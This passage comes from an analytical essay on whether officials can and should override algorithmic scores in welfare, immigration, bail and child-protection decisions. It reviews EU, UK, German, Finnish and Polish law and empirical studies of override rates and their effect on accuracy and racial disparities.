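The court disagreed, holding that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to a refusal. If only the lender's step counted, the applicant would be left without an explanation of the score, because the lender did not know how SCHUFA had produced it and SCHUFA would not have to explain it. The EDPS similarly suggests that, as a starting point, agencies treat a system as if it were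 deciding alone when officials rely heavily on its recommendations.

SCHUFA is a private company, but the reasoning in the case also applies to public services. A European copy of the Australian home care system would probably fall under Article 22 even if a delegate signed every decision, because the delegate must follow the level the algorithm assigns, not just draw on it.

The resulting protection is mostly procedural. Parliament could authorise the system by statute if it included safeguards. According to the court, these must include at least a right to human intervention, a chance to put one's view, and a right to challenge the decision. Someone in Mavis's position under EU law could therefore explain her falls and her eyesight to a human reviewer. But Article 22 does not specify what the reviewer may change, and if the statute requires the budget to follow the formula, the reviewer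 must follow it too.

One of the court's safeguards might reach further, because it requires the organisation responsible to use appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures and keep the risk of error low. A claimant could argue that a formula is not an appropriate procedure if it predicts longer survival for people because they have cancer, as the British liver score did. This would challenge a specification error, and if it succeeded, it could help everyone the formula had scored wrongly. The safeguard would be much harder to use against a formula that predicts need accurately but allocates too little money to meet it.

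### Override powers in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is more specific about what a reviewer must be able to do. It classifies AI as high-risk when public authorities use it to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services. Article 14 requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, and stay aware that they may trust it too much. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation.

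Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Counting the information that Article 14 requires, the Act plainly includes three of the five conditions. "Support" could be read to include enough time and protection from a hostile manager, but the Act mentions neither.

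Article 14 is the most promising of the European rules for a person whose result was computed correctly. Its override power is not confined to malfunctions, so an official could use it when an output is accurate but still wrong for the person. However, Article 14 aims to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and it is unclear whether an inadequate care budget counts as such a risk. A more serious obstacle is that Article 14 is a rule about how to build software. If national law fixes a benefit at six hours a week, an override button does not obviously entitle an official to award ten. No court has yet had to decide whether the "authority" in Article 26 must include legal power over the benefit itself.

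The Act also does not cover every classification system. Its preamble excludes programs that only carry out rules written entirely by people, so the Act probably does not cover a plain points table. A regression formula with weights estimated from data is more likely to count as AI, though this is debatable. The distinction is odd for the person being classified, who may need an override just as badly under a points table.

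These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. That year the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for systems of this kind, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make their older systems comply. Someone who applies for a benefit in 2026 cannot yet rely on either article.

### The British test of meaningful involvement

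Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since rewritten Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing whether the involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. Ministers can also make regulations stating that particular kinds of involvement do or do not count. The new rules took effect in February 2026.

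Putting the word "meaningful" into the statute is better than leaving it to guidance. The British regulator had already warned, in guidance that Green quotes, that a decision does not escape Article 22 just because someone has "rubber-stamped" it. But Parliament did not list the conditions for meaningful involvement, and the aged care assessor shows why that matters. She may spend three hours with an older person, and her answers shape everything that follows. But she has no part in the step from those answers to the funding level, and on a sensible reading the decision is made at that step. An agency could argue that her work on the assessment makes her meaningfully involved in the decision, and the words of the Act do not rule that out.

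If human involvement in a decision is not meaningful, the agency must tell the person about the decision, let them make representations and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. None of these safeguards applies if the involvement is meaningful. The Act allows solely automated decisions more widely than before, but keeps tighter limits on those that use health data and other sensitive information.

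A British applicant with a correct but inadequate result is therefore in much the same position as one in the EU. The Act may allow the applicant to speak to an official, but the benefit rules determine whether that official can change the amount.

### Germany and Finland, where discretion limits automation

German and Finnish law start from the kind of decision the agency is making. Since 2017, Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has let an authority fully automate a decision only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has no discretion and no margin of judgement (latitude in applying a vague criterion, such as whether someone is suitable for a post). A person must therefore make any choice the law leaves to the authority.

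The separate codes for taxes and social benefits set a looser limit, allowing full automation unless there is reason for an official to deal with the individual case. Under all three laws, an authority that uses automation must consider relevant facts that the person reports and the automated process would miss. The tax code also provides for a free-text field where taxpayers can point out something that needs an official's attention, and filling it in takes the case out of the fully automated process. But in the Australian form, the algorithm ignores the free-text boxes.

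Under a 2023 amendment to Finland's Administrative Procedure Act, an authority may automate a decision if the case contains nothing that the authority has judged in advance to need individual consideration, or if an official has already assessed the parts that do. The program must follow rules drawn up in advance from the law, which in effect keeps machine learning from making the decision. The person affected must also have access to a free internal review.

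These laws can help someone whose case fits the rules badly, but only if the underlying law gives an official discretion. A German authority that has discretion cannot leave the decision to a formula and then defend the result by saying that the formula ran correctly. But the Finnish rule would allow something close to the Australian arrangement, in which an assessor judges how well Mavis can walk and cook, which is the part that needs individual consideration, and a program turns that judgement into a budget.

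### When the legislature removes the discretion first

The girl who lives 2.8 kilometres from school shows the limit of the German approach. Suppose the law provides that a council *may* give a bus pass to a child whose walk to school is dangerous. The council has discretion, so an official has to consider the fast road on the girl's route. If the legislature then changes the law so that the council *must* give a pass to every child who lives more than three kilometres away and to nobody else, the official has nothing left to decide. The council may now automate the whole process if a legal provision permits it, and refusing the girl a pass is lawful.

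The rule on automation has stayed the same throughout. It protects whatever discretion officials currently have but gives the legislature no reason to leave them any. It may even encourage the legislature to remove that discretion, because an agency that wants to save money by automating must first ask for stricter rules. Something similar happened at the Dutch student grants office, which had no such limit on automation. A very detailed law came in 1986, and after that the computer made and printed the decisions.

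The duty to consider unusual facts does not help the girl either. Her parents can report the traffic, and the council must consider what they say. But traffic has no legal effect under the new law, so the council can consider it fully and still refuse the pass.

All this can reasonably be defended, because an elected legislature is entitled to make distance the test and did so by a public vote for which voters can punish it. A constitutional court may still strike the rule down if it treats people unequally without good reason. This is far better than a program that removes officials' discretion while the statute still grants it, as happened with Australian job seekers' payments. The defence is weaker when the discretion is removed by secondary rules that few legislators read, as in Australian aged care. In Finland, the authority itself judges in advance which circumstances need individual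 consideration, so it can miss one without any vote.

### Polish job centres and the 0.58 per cent

Polish job centres had the legal power that Australian assessors lack. From 2014 to 2019 they used a program to sort unemployed people into three profiles. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska describe the program in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. The answers to eight of its 24 questions, such as age and length of unemployment, came from records, and a counsellor filled in the other 16 during an interview. The program used the answers to calculate two scores, "distance from labour market" and "job readiness", which determined the person's profile.

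According to figures published by HIIG, a Berlin research institute, 2 per cent of unemployed people were in the first profile, 65 per cent in the second and 33 per cent in the third. People in the third could not use the regular programmes, and the centres seldom ran the special ones meant for them. Nobody could appeal against a profile, but the counsellor could replace the program's choice with another profile even when the answers were correct.

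According to labour ministry statistics cited by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, counsellors changed the profile assigned by the algorithm in 0.58 per cent of cases, though 49.3 per cent of counsellors had done so at least once.

The other four conditions were poorly met. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people for each counsellor, and the average interview that December lasted 5.2 minutes, about 20 seconds per question. The ministry kept the algorithm secret until a court ordered its disclosure in 2016. Counsellors who changed a profile had to type a justification and saw an on-screen warning that the system recorded every change. According to the EDPS, counsellors also lacked training and clear guidance on when to step in, and some local managers discouraged or banned changes that the law allowed because they feared scrutiny from above.

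*How context matters* (2025), an article on frontline oversight in welfare administration, notes that earlier research on why people defer to computers had focused on cognitive limitations. In Poland, policy, office organisation, professional norms and the software also shaped what counsellors did. A counsellor with 20 seconds per question and a nervous manager may see that a profile is wrong and still defer to it.

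Even the official purpose of the override was narrow. In its training materials, the ministry told counsellors they could change a profile when a person's attitude did not seem to match their answers. This addressed doubts about the data, which arose from the suspicion that unemployed people would lie to get a better profile. Counsellors who believed every answer but thought the formula unfair got little encouragement to change the profile.

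The program also had problems that no counsellor could have fixed. Mazur's case study of the algorithm found discrepancies between the law and the program that went far beyond adapting legal language for a computer and amounted to political decisions. In 2018 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal objected that a ministerial regulation set out the data for profiling, when a statute should have done so. The government ended the scheme the following year.

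### Why a low override rate proves little

It is tempting to read 0.58 per cent as proof that counsellors simply obeyed the machine. The figure cannot support that on its own. Leaving aside correct results that officials change by mistake,

override rate = share of results that are wrong × share of wrong results that officials change

The share of profiles that counsellors change does not show how well they catch errors. They would change about 0.6 per cent of all profiles if 0.6 per cent were wrong and they changed nearly all of those, but also if 20 per cent were wrong and they changed only 3 in every 100 of those. In the second case, nearly a fifth of clients would be left with a wrong profile.

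The two ministry figures are also consistent with each other. About half of all counsellors had used the power, but a counsellor who profiled 234 people and changed 0.58 per cent of the results would have changed only one or two.

The strongest reason for caution is that counsellors could also influence the profile through the questions. They decided whether and how to ask each one and which of the listed answers matched the reply. The unemployed person could not see the list. One question asked what made it difficult to take a job and offered 22 answers, none of which was homelessness. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found that a counsellor might record a homeless man's problem as "too much competition" if employers wanted an address, or as poor self-presentation if he was dirty. A person asked about moving abroad for work might say yes, if the pay was good, and the counsellor had to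 record either yes or no. A counsellor who can steer the answers may never need to override the result, and the 0.58 per cent does not include this steering.

A higher rate also does not mean that officials are helping people. Counsellors described one strategy of making sure a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the score, which cut the person off from most support. This would appear in the statistics as human judgement.

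The EDPS discusses a similar figure from Spain, where an external audit found that police followed a domestic violence risk tool in 95 per cent of cases. It treats the figure as a reason to ask how independent the officers' judgement was, but allows that they may have trusted the tool for good reason. To find out, someone would have to give a random sample of cases to experienced people who could not see the tool's answer. If such people disagreed with the Polish program in a fifth of cases, a rate of one change in 170 would suggest that its reviewers were pressured or passive, whereas near-total agreement would suggest that the program was good.

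### A British tool that makes rejection harder

The Home Office, the British interior ministry, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to search migrants' records and recommend whose case officials should look at next and for what action. An official then accepts or rejects the recommendation.

The ICO's *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2024), a ruling by Britain's information regulator on a request for documents about the tool, includes the Home Office's account. The department told the regulator that it sets no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations and encourages staff to reject one when the action is not appropriate. By its account, an accepted recommendation takes effect only when the official enters the action in the main casework system. Staff also check a random sample of data or rules each year.

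On that description, IPIC leaves officials more authority than the aged care algorithm does. An official may reject a recommendation even if the data are right and the rules worked as intended. "Not appropriate" is a judgement about the person, and it could cover a man who meets every criterion for enforcement but is recovering from surgery.

The regulator's notice confirms that officials can reject recommendations, but the disclosed documents suggest that rejecting one is harder than accepting it. *Automating the hostile environment*, an article by Privacy International, the campaign group that spent a year obtaining the documents, reports that officials must explain their decision only when they reject a recommendation, and that a rejection can be changed for longer than an acceptance. The evidence for these differences is the group's own reading of the documents.

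If the group's reading is correct, officials spend extra time only when they reject a recommendation. An official who handles 60 recommendations a day and needs five minutes to explain each rejection would spend an extra hour and 40 minutes if they rejected a third of them, and no extra time if they accepted them all. An official with a backlog would therefore have a reason to accept recommendations even without trusting the computer. Officials also have longer to change a rejection to an acceptance than the reverse, which further favors acceptance.

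Asking officials for reasons when they reject a recommendation gives managers a record of where the rules work badly and discourages rejections made out of favouritism. Those arguments apply to acceptances too, because a careless acceptance can lead to enforcement against the wrong person. Requiring reasons only for disagreement implies that the computer's answer needs no justification. How much this changes officials' behaviour is unknown without figures on how often they reject recommendations and in which kinds of case.

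The two sides also disagree about the tool's scope. The Home Office says IPIC only sets priorities and does not recommend whether to grant an application or bail. Privacy International points to training materials that mention bail conditions, removals, and cases under the scheme for EU citizens living in Britain. The ICO accepted the department's explanation, including its claim that the tool does not make automated decisions. However, the ICO was deciding whether the department could withhold parts of the documents, which did not require it to test how carefully officials review what the tool proposes. On 18 August 2025, Privacy International complained to the ICO about the department's use of personal data in IPIC and a second tool (*Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*).

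The official's power to reject a recommendation helps a migrant only if the official uses it unprompted. Privacy International reports that the Home Office does not tell people the algorithm exists, so they have no reason to explain why its recommendation would be wrong for them. The department withholds the details because, it says, migrants could use them to avoid enforcement. That is a plausible reason to hide the exact criteria, but a poor reason to hide the fact that the tool exists.

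### A final say in a Dutch benefits office

A Dutch city's public register of algorithms includes the familiar assurance that a caseworker has the final say when using Avola, a rule engine that helps caseworkers decide who is eligible for welfare. A rule engine is a program that applies written legal rules to a person's details. To test this assurance, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, asked people to map the system around Avola. They then used a safety engineering method to trace how harm could get past each safeguard.

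A legal adviser from a civil society group noticed that the register could not show the conditions in which caseworkers decide, such as whether they are short of time or must justify each departure from Avola to quality assurance staff. The Polish counsellors had worked under both pressures. De Troya and colleagues add that, with rule engines in particular, caseworkers may believe the system simply "implements the law" and cannot be wrong, and so miss an error in Avola's output caused by outdated records.

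The city could not say how often Avola was wrong. The human rights assessment of the tool that the researchers read did not track error rates. Asked how the city measured errors, staff had written that "it happens, but it is so marginal that no number can be attached". Errors may be rare, but without a count the city cannot know whether caseworkers catch them. If a resident complains, someone new may not review the case, because the municipality passes the complaint to the caseworker responsible for it.

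All of this describes how the safeguard could fail, with no evidence of how often it does. The study had eight participants, from the municipality, the ombudsman's office and civil society groups, and none was a caseworker. The researchers built their scenarios by reasoning from the maps. They observed no decisions and counted no overrides.

Their main scenario is also about an input error, which a caseworker with enough time could correct. But if the result is correct, the city has coded the law accurately, and the law leaves no choice, a caseworker who overrides Avola is overriding the law. The caseworker then has the final say only as the last person to apply the rule, while a resident whom the rule treats badly needs someone who is allowed to depart from it.

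## Whether official discretion improves decisions

An official who may depart from a rule can help someone whom it treats badly, but may also replace a good result with a worse one. That danger is the basis of the best argument for barring overrides:

1. Officials treat similar people differently.
2. A common rule reduces those differences.
3. Officials who override the rule make decisions less accurate, or bring back bias that the rule had removed.
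4. Agencies should therefore bar overrides.

Australia's health department relied mainly on consistency when it defended its aged care rule. Consistency alone may not justify barring overrides, because an agency might accept some inconsistency in return for better decisions. The argument is much stronger if overrides also put more people in the wrong category, since even someone who cares only about accuracy then has a reason to bar them.

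Suppose a formula places 1,000 people in one of two categories and gets 100 of them wrong. If officials may override it, then

errors afterwards = errors before − wrong results corrected + right results spoiled.

Suppose a formula gets 100 of 1,000 results wrong, and officials change 60 of the results. If 40 of those were wrong, the errors fall to 100 − 40 + 20 = 80. If only 20 were wrong, the errors rise to 100 − 20 + 40 = 120. Overrides reduce the number of errors only if more than half of the changed results were wrong. This is hard to achieve, because an official who picked results at random would find a wrong one only one time in ten. It is easier when the formula is less accurate.

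### Huq's right to a well-calibrated decision

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, makes the most developed legal version of the argument in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). Huq considers four grounds for a right to have a human decide: accuracy across the population, a person's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the need for reasoned and individual decisions, and wider effects on society. He concludes that none justifies a general right. People also design the machine and choose its data, so humans always take part at some point, and the real dispute is about when.

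Huq's example from Flint, Michigan, shows how a preference for human decisions can lead to worse ones. In 2018 the city stopped using a machine-learning tool that was very good at locating defective water pipes, because residents wanted people to choose where to dig. Those people found defective pipes at a far lower rate than the tool had.

Huq instead proposes a court-enforceable right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". In statistics, a risk score is well calibrated if events happen about as often as it predicts, so that about 20 in every 100 people given a 20 per cent risk of falling do fall. Huq uses the phrase more broadly, to include due process, privacy and equality. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024) sums up the proposal as a right to better decisions, whether humans or machines make them.

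Huq is also wary of individual appeals. In an essay for the magazine Psyche, Huq imagines a case in which mostly wealthy parents object to their children's low grades. If the grades are right and the reviewers are too easily persuaded, the appeals add errors. Huq would therefore have reviewers examine the tool's overall performance as well as single cases.

Huq's argument is better than the one Australian officials gave, partly because it comes with conditions. Huq would not let machines decide where there is no good measurable outcome to predict or where the decision requires a moral judgement, and would let people challenge the tool itself in court. The argument does not support the ban on overrides in Australian aged care, because there was no published evidence that the formula predicted need well, and the internal review offered no way to dispute the formula.

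Calibration also guarantees little for any one person. If 200 of 1,000 people need nursing care, a program that gives all 1,000 a 20 per cent chance of needing it is perfectly calibrated, but nobody could use it to decide who should get a nurse. An agency would also have to show that its scores separate the people who need care from those who do not.

### How differently officials treat similar people

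The best evidence of inconsistency comes from bail decisions. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023; published in The Review of Economic Studies in 2025), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied 62 judges who decided which defendants to release before trial in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. Within each shift, the court in effect assigned cases to judges at random, so no judge should have had a more dangerous set of defendants than the others. Yet some judges released just over 70 per cent of defendants and others more than 95 per cent.

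A defendant's freedom therefore depended partly on which judge was on duty. This is stronger evidence than the regional differences that Australian officials cited. It also shows that advice alone does not make officials consistent, since all 62 judges received recommendations from the same algorithm.

Albright (2023) found that recommendations for lenient bail in Kentucky widened the gap between Black and white defendants in who received it, even among defendants with identical risk scores. Judges differed in how readily they followed the recommendations.

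Even a binding formula depends on the information that officials enter. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) reports on two years of fieldwork at an American child welfare agency where caseworkers had to collect details about families and enter them into several algorithms. Faults in the tools led to inconsistent and unreliable decisions, and caseworkers did extra work to repair the damage. Fieldwork at one agency cannot show how common these problems are. But an agency that claims its decisions are consistent should test the whole process, the assessors' work as well as the computer's, for example by sending two assessors separately to the same 200 people and comparing the resulting funding levels.

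### Bail judges who departed from the algorithm

The bail study also provides the strongest evidence that overrides reduce accuracy. It covers 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020. The algorithm gave each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a court date and one for the risk of a new arrest. It recommended jail for anyone who scored 6 for new arrests, about 16 per cent of cases. Judges could override the recommendation for any reason. They jailed 12 per cent of the people the algorithm would have released and released 54 per cent of those it would have jailed, an overall override rate of 18 per cent.

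The standard for a correct decision was unusually clear because these judges could legally consider only whether a defendant would miss court or commit a new crime. Angelova and colleagues counted either a missed court date or a new arrest as misconduct.

Lenient judges release riskier people, so simply comparing misconduct rates would have been unfair to them. The researchers instead compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 85 per cent of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the court had released the 85 per cent with the lowest risk scores.

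That question is hard to answer because nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released. The researchers relied on the near-random assignment of cases, which gave judges similar groups of defendants. Some judges released almost everyone below a given score, so their results approximate what would happen if everyone below that score were released. The researchers plotted misconduct against release rates for all the judges and extended the line to a release rate of 100 per cent. They repeated this for a range of scores to estimate how the algorithm would have performed.

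They estimate that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they departed from it (standard error 6 percentage points), and that 69 per cent did worse than a random choice would have done (standard error 14 points). Misconduct was on average 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm, an increase of about 15 per cent.

One pair of numbers is particularly awkward for the judges. Among the people they released, 15.9 per cent missed court or were arrested again. The estimate for releasing everybody is only 14.7 per cent. Since the judges released 83 per cent of defendants, the implied rate for those who stayed in jail is

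(14.7 − 0.83 × 15.9) ÷ 0.17 ≈ 9 per cent.

On these figures, the judges jailed people who were safer than those they released. The 9 per cent estimate is very rough, because a one-point error in the 14.7 figure would change it by about six points. But even if the two groups were equally risky, the judges' choices about whom to jail would have done nothing to reduce misconduct.

The researchers also weighted each kind of misconduct by its estimated cost to society, in case the judges were good at preventing serious crimes and less concerned about missed court dates. With this weighting, 91 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm.

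### What the better judges did

The other 10 per cent, about six judges, did better than the algorithm and tended to treat white and non-white defendants more equally. The researchers could not reliably identify each of these judges, so they compared a group that had very probably done worse than the algorithm with the remaining judges.

The better and weaker groups of judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates, and for defendants who looked alike on the facts the algorithm used. The groups seem to differ in how they used other information. In a survey of the judges, the better group gave more importance to mental health, drug use and whether a defendant could afford bail, while the weaker group gave more importance to demographic factors such as race.

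The weaker judges also gave too much weight to facts that predicted little, such as an address in another state. After hearing a case in which someone had been arrested for serious violence while on bail, they became more likely to jail other, low-risk defendants. The better judges more often released people on conditions such as drug treatment or counselling. Former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges, but years of experience and a law degree made no clear difference.

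These results are a serious problem for the view that giving officials the authority to override is enough. However, the judges had little chance to learn about the defendant. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which was by video link and usually lasted less than five minutes, and they typically asked the defendant nothing. Lipsky's defence of discretion depends on officials noticing things about the person in front of them, and these judges hardly met that person. An aged care assessor who spends three hours in someone's home may do better, though only a study of assessors could establish that.

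### A technical fault in Allegheny County

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child protection hotline staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, a program has given them a score from 1 to 20, using public records to predict whether a child will be placed away from home or reported again. If the placement score is 18 or more, the program labels the report a "mandatory" investigation, but staff can still decline to investigate if a supervisor agrees.

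For a time, a fault made some database searches return zeros, so staff saw wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores for 11,802 referrals and compared them with those staff had seen. Most were the same or close, but the researchers could use the exceptions to see how staff handled wrong scores in real cases.

Staff investigated 66 per cent of all reports with a mandatory label, but only 57 per cent of those that had the label by mistake. They were better at allowing for errors when the displayed score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 per cent of the rest. They investigated reports that should have had a mandatory label at about the same rate, however low the displayed score was.

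The outcomes suggest that staff had good reasons. After investigation, the county accepted for services more than half of the families whose displayed score of 11 to 15 was too low, compared with 15 per cent of other families in that range.

In this study, a decision counted as correct if it agreed with the recalculated score, so the results show people catching a malfunction. Staff could still open the county's records and see the facts the program had missed, and many had learned to assess reports before the score was introduced. De-Arteaga and colleagues think both helped.

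A specification error would not have left the same clue. Suppose the formula gave too little weight to a parent's recent relapse into drug use. Recalculating the score from the records would then produce the same number. A worker who saw the danger and departed from the score would count as mistaken in a study of this kind. So the Allegheny result does not by itself show that officials can recognise a bad rule.

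Broad discretion can be useful even against malfunctions, the errors that a narrower power is supposed to cover. The hotline staff did not know that a database was returning zeros. They thought that some reports were more worrying than their scores indicated, and they were free to act on that. If they had needed to prove a malfunction first, they would have had to follow the wrong scores until somebody found the fault.

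### Overrides and racial gaps

In 2022 Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues used the same county's data to study how staff decisions affected racial disparities. They compared staff decisions with what would have happened if the county had investigated every child the tool rated as high risk and no others. The county soon sent them better data, and *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeated the calculations for 35,697 children.

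| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Staff using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |

Following the tool alone would have led to investigations of more children of both races, which could explain some of the larger gap in percentage points. But the relative difference would also have been larger, with Black children 36 per cent more likely than white children to be investigated, compared with 16 per cent when staff decided. By departing from the tool, staff prevented a wider gap but did little to reduce the one that already existed.

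These figures do not show which set of decisions was right. If the county's records reflect years of closer attention to Black families, the tool would repeat that bias and the staff were right to resist it. If Black children were really in more danger, equal rates of investigation would leave some of them unprotected.

The researchers also tried to measure accuracy. In the original data, the tool alone was right for 51.0 per cent of children and staff for 46.5 per cent. In the corrected data, the tool was right for 48.4 per cent and staff for 50.4 per cent. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think that their data show which is more accurate. They add that accuracy was measured against the outcome the tool was designed to predict, which staff were not trying to predict. An investigation can also lead to a placement, so the decision to investigate partly determines the outcome used to judge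 it.

Elsewhere, overrides have had the opposite effect on racial disparities. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on algorithms and judges, cites a study of sentencing by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac. They found that a defendant's age, marital status, employment and race all predicted when judges departed from the algorithm's advice, and that Black defendants got longer sentences. Albright's Kentucky results suggest the same. Overrides therefore bring back bias in some courts, but in Allegheny County banning them would have made the disparity much larger.

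### A randomised trial in Colorado

None of these studies randomized which cases had an algorithm. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) did, in a trial in a large Colorado county that ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and included 4,681 children. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. Only for families in one group could the teams see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether a child would go into foster care within two years. The teams did not have to follow the score, but they looked it up in at least 73 per cent of the cases where it was available.

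Grimon and Mills judged decisions by whether children later came to harm, using statewide hospital records from outside the child protection system. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21 per cent lower in the group with scores. An index of six types of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations, a modest change that was barely statistically significant.

The teams achieved this without investigating more families overall or more of the children with high scores. They seem to have combined the score with information the program did not have. The program used a family's history but not the new allegation, which the team had just heard in full. Notes from the meetings show that teams with a score talked more about who had custody and what had recently changed.

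The trial is good evidence that officials with an algorithm can do better than officials without one, but weaker evidence that they do better than an algorithm alone. State law ruled out letting the algorithm decide, so Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30 per cent of children with the highest scores. Even under assumptions that favoured the algorithm, the teams did slightly better, though the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The teams had a clearer advantage in which families they investigated, since the algorithm alone would have sent investigators to more Hispanic and low-income families without evidence of a greater reduction in harm.

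Colorado's social workers had three advantages over the bail judges: they had important information that the program lacked, they knew what it lacked, and they had to persuade colleagues before acting. The trial did not vary these conditions separately, so it cannot show which mattered most. Still, the contrast is a reason to be careful about applying the bail result to every kind of official.

### Experiments on when people follow advice

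Experimenters can control whether the advice is correct. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares 1,592 members of the American public with cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The public followed incorrect advice, an error known as automation bias, in 9 per cent of trials, and the cadets did so in 3.9 per cent. Both groups more often rejected correct advice, which is called algorithm aversion.

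Algorithm aversion supports the case for a ban, because people who are allowed to reject advice will reject some good advice. But a ban also forces officials to follow all the bad advice. The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow incorrect advice, though they too were reluctant to accept correct advice.

Earlier laboratory work gave little reason to expect people to improve on a score. *Man and machine* describes a 2019 experiment by Green and Yiling Chen in which people predicted how defendants would behave. Seeing an algorithm's prediction made them more accurate, but still significantly less accurate than the algorithm. Results like these help explain why Green, in the survey of oversight policies, doubts that officials can be relied on to correct algorithms.

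Officials might also accept advice selectively. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested this in three Dutch experiments. Participants saw a prediction that a teacher would perform badly, along with evidence that contradicted it. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. In the first two experiments, with 605 and 904 participants, people did not defer to the algorithm more than to the expert. In the second, they were more likely to accept the prediction if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority.

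The bias did not appear in the third experiment, which used 1,345 civil servants. The experiment took place shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal made officials more alert to discrimination, which is plausible, but the experiment cannot confirm this or show how long the effect would last. The experiments also had no correct answer about the teacher. They measured whether people treated the same evidence differently depending on ethnicity, which is a fault whatever the right decision was.

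### From poor overrides to a ban

An agency should not necessarily ban all overrides, even if most are bad. In the city whose bail decisions were studied, the best policy would be to let the better judges override the algorithm and make the others follow it. But the researchers could not reliably identify the better judges, even with more than three years of records, and a smaller agency would find this even harder.

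There are options between a ban and complete freedom. The court could teach judges to depart from the algorithm for the kinds of reasons that the better judges used, such as a defendant's mental health. An agency could also limit the number of overrides, an approach that *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) explores in homelessness services. Either option would need evidence that it works in a given agency, and so would a ban.

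Part of that evidence must be about the formula's accuracy. The city had tested the bail algorithm on local defendants and updated it several times, and it did almost as well as a more sophisticated machine-learning model. Judges who departed from it were therefore departing from a good prediction. If a formula gets 400 of 1,000 people wrong instead of 100, an official has four times as many errors to find and fewer correct decisions to overturn. An agency cannot use the bail result to defend a formula whose accuracy nobody has measured.

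### Which outcome counts

Every accuracy figure depends on which outcome is measured. For bail, the law specifies that outcome. Angelova and colleagues warn that their method does not carry over easily to sentencing or college admissions, where decision-makers may pursue several aims at once. A judge who gives a shorter sentence than the algorithm recommends might be bad at predicting crime, or might think the offender deserves mercy.

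Home care is closer to sentencing than to bail in this respect. Joan, whose daughter helps her every morning, may be very unlikely to enter a nursing home in the next year. If the service's only aim is to keep people out of nursing homes, a formula that gives Joan a small budget is accurate, and an assessor who raises it has made a mistake. But if the service is also meant to let her daughter keep a job, the assessor may be right. More data about nursing homes would not settle the disagreement, because people could agree on every fact and prediction about Joan and still disagree about what the service owes her daughter.

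A good prediction can also lead to a poor decision if it predicts the wrong quantity. Imagine that one child has a 40 per cent risk of serious harm, which an investigation would reduce to 38 per cent. Another has a 20 per cent risk, which an investigation would reduce to 8 per cent. A perfectly accurate risk score puts the first child ahead. A social worker who can visit only one family would prevent more harm by visiting the second:

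benefit = risk without a visit − risk with a visit

so the benefit is 2 points for the first child and 12 for the second. Grimon and Mills think this may be part of what happened in Colorado, where teams reduced harm without concentrating on the highest scores. Judged by whether they followed the score, those teams would look careless.

Some researchers avoid the difficulty by not defining a correct decision. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in selective college admissions, tests only whether the same applicant would get a different decision if the score were different. This is a good way to find out whether reviewers pass on arbitrary variation in scores, but by design it does not show whether the reviewer or the algorithm is right about the applicant.

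### Exceptions to an accurate rule

Even when everyone agrees on the outcome and the formula predicts it well, some people will still get the wrong result. Sarah Cen and Manish Raghavan argue in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) that whoever applies such a rule should seriously consider that a person may be an exception to it. They do not mean that everyone is an exception, or that anyone who claims to be one should get a different result.

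"The Right to Be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule" proposes three considerations for deciding whether to exempt someone from a rule: how far the rule takes account of that person (individualization), how much doubt about them remains (uncertainty), and what they could lose from the decision (harm). A council might reasonably ignore a small doubt about a parking permit, but the same doubt deserves more attention if someone could go without meals.

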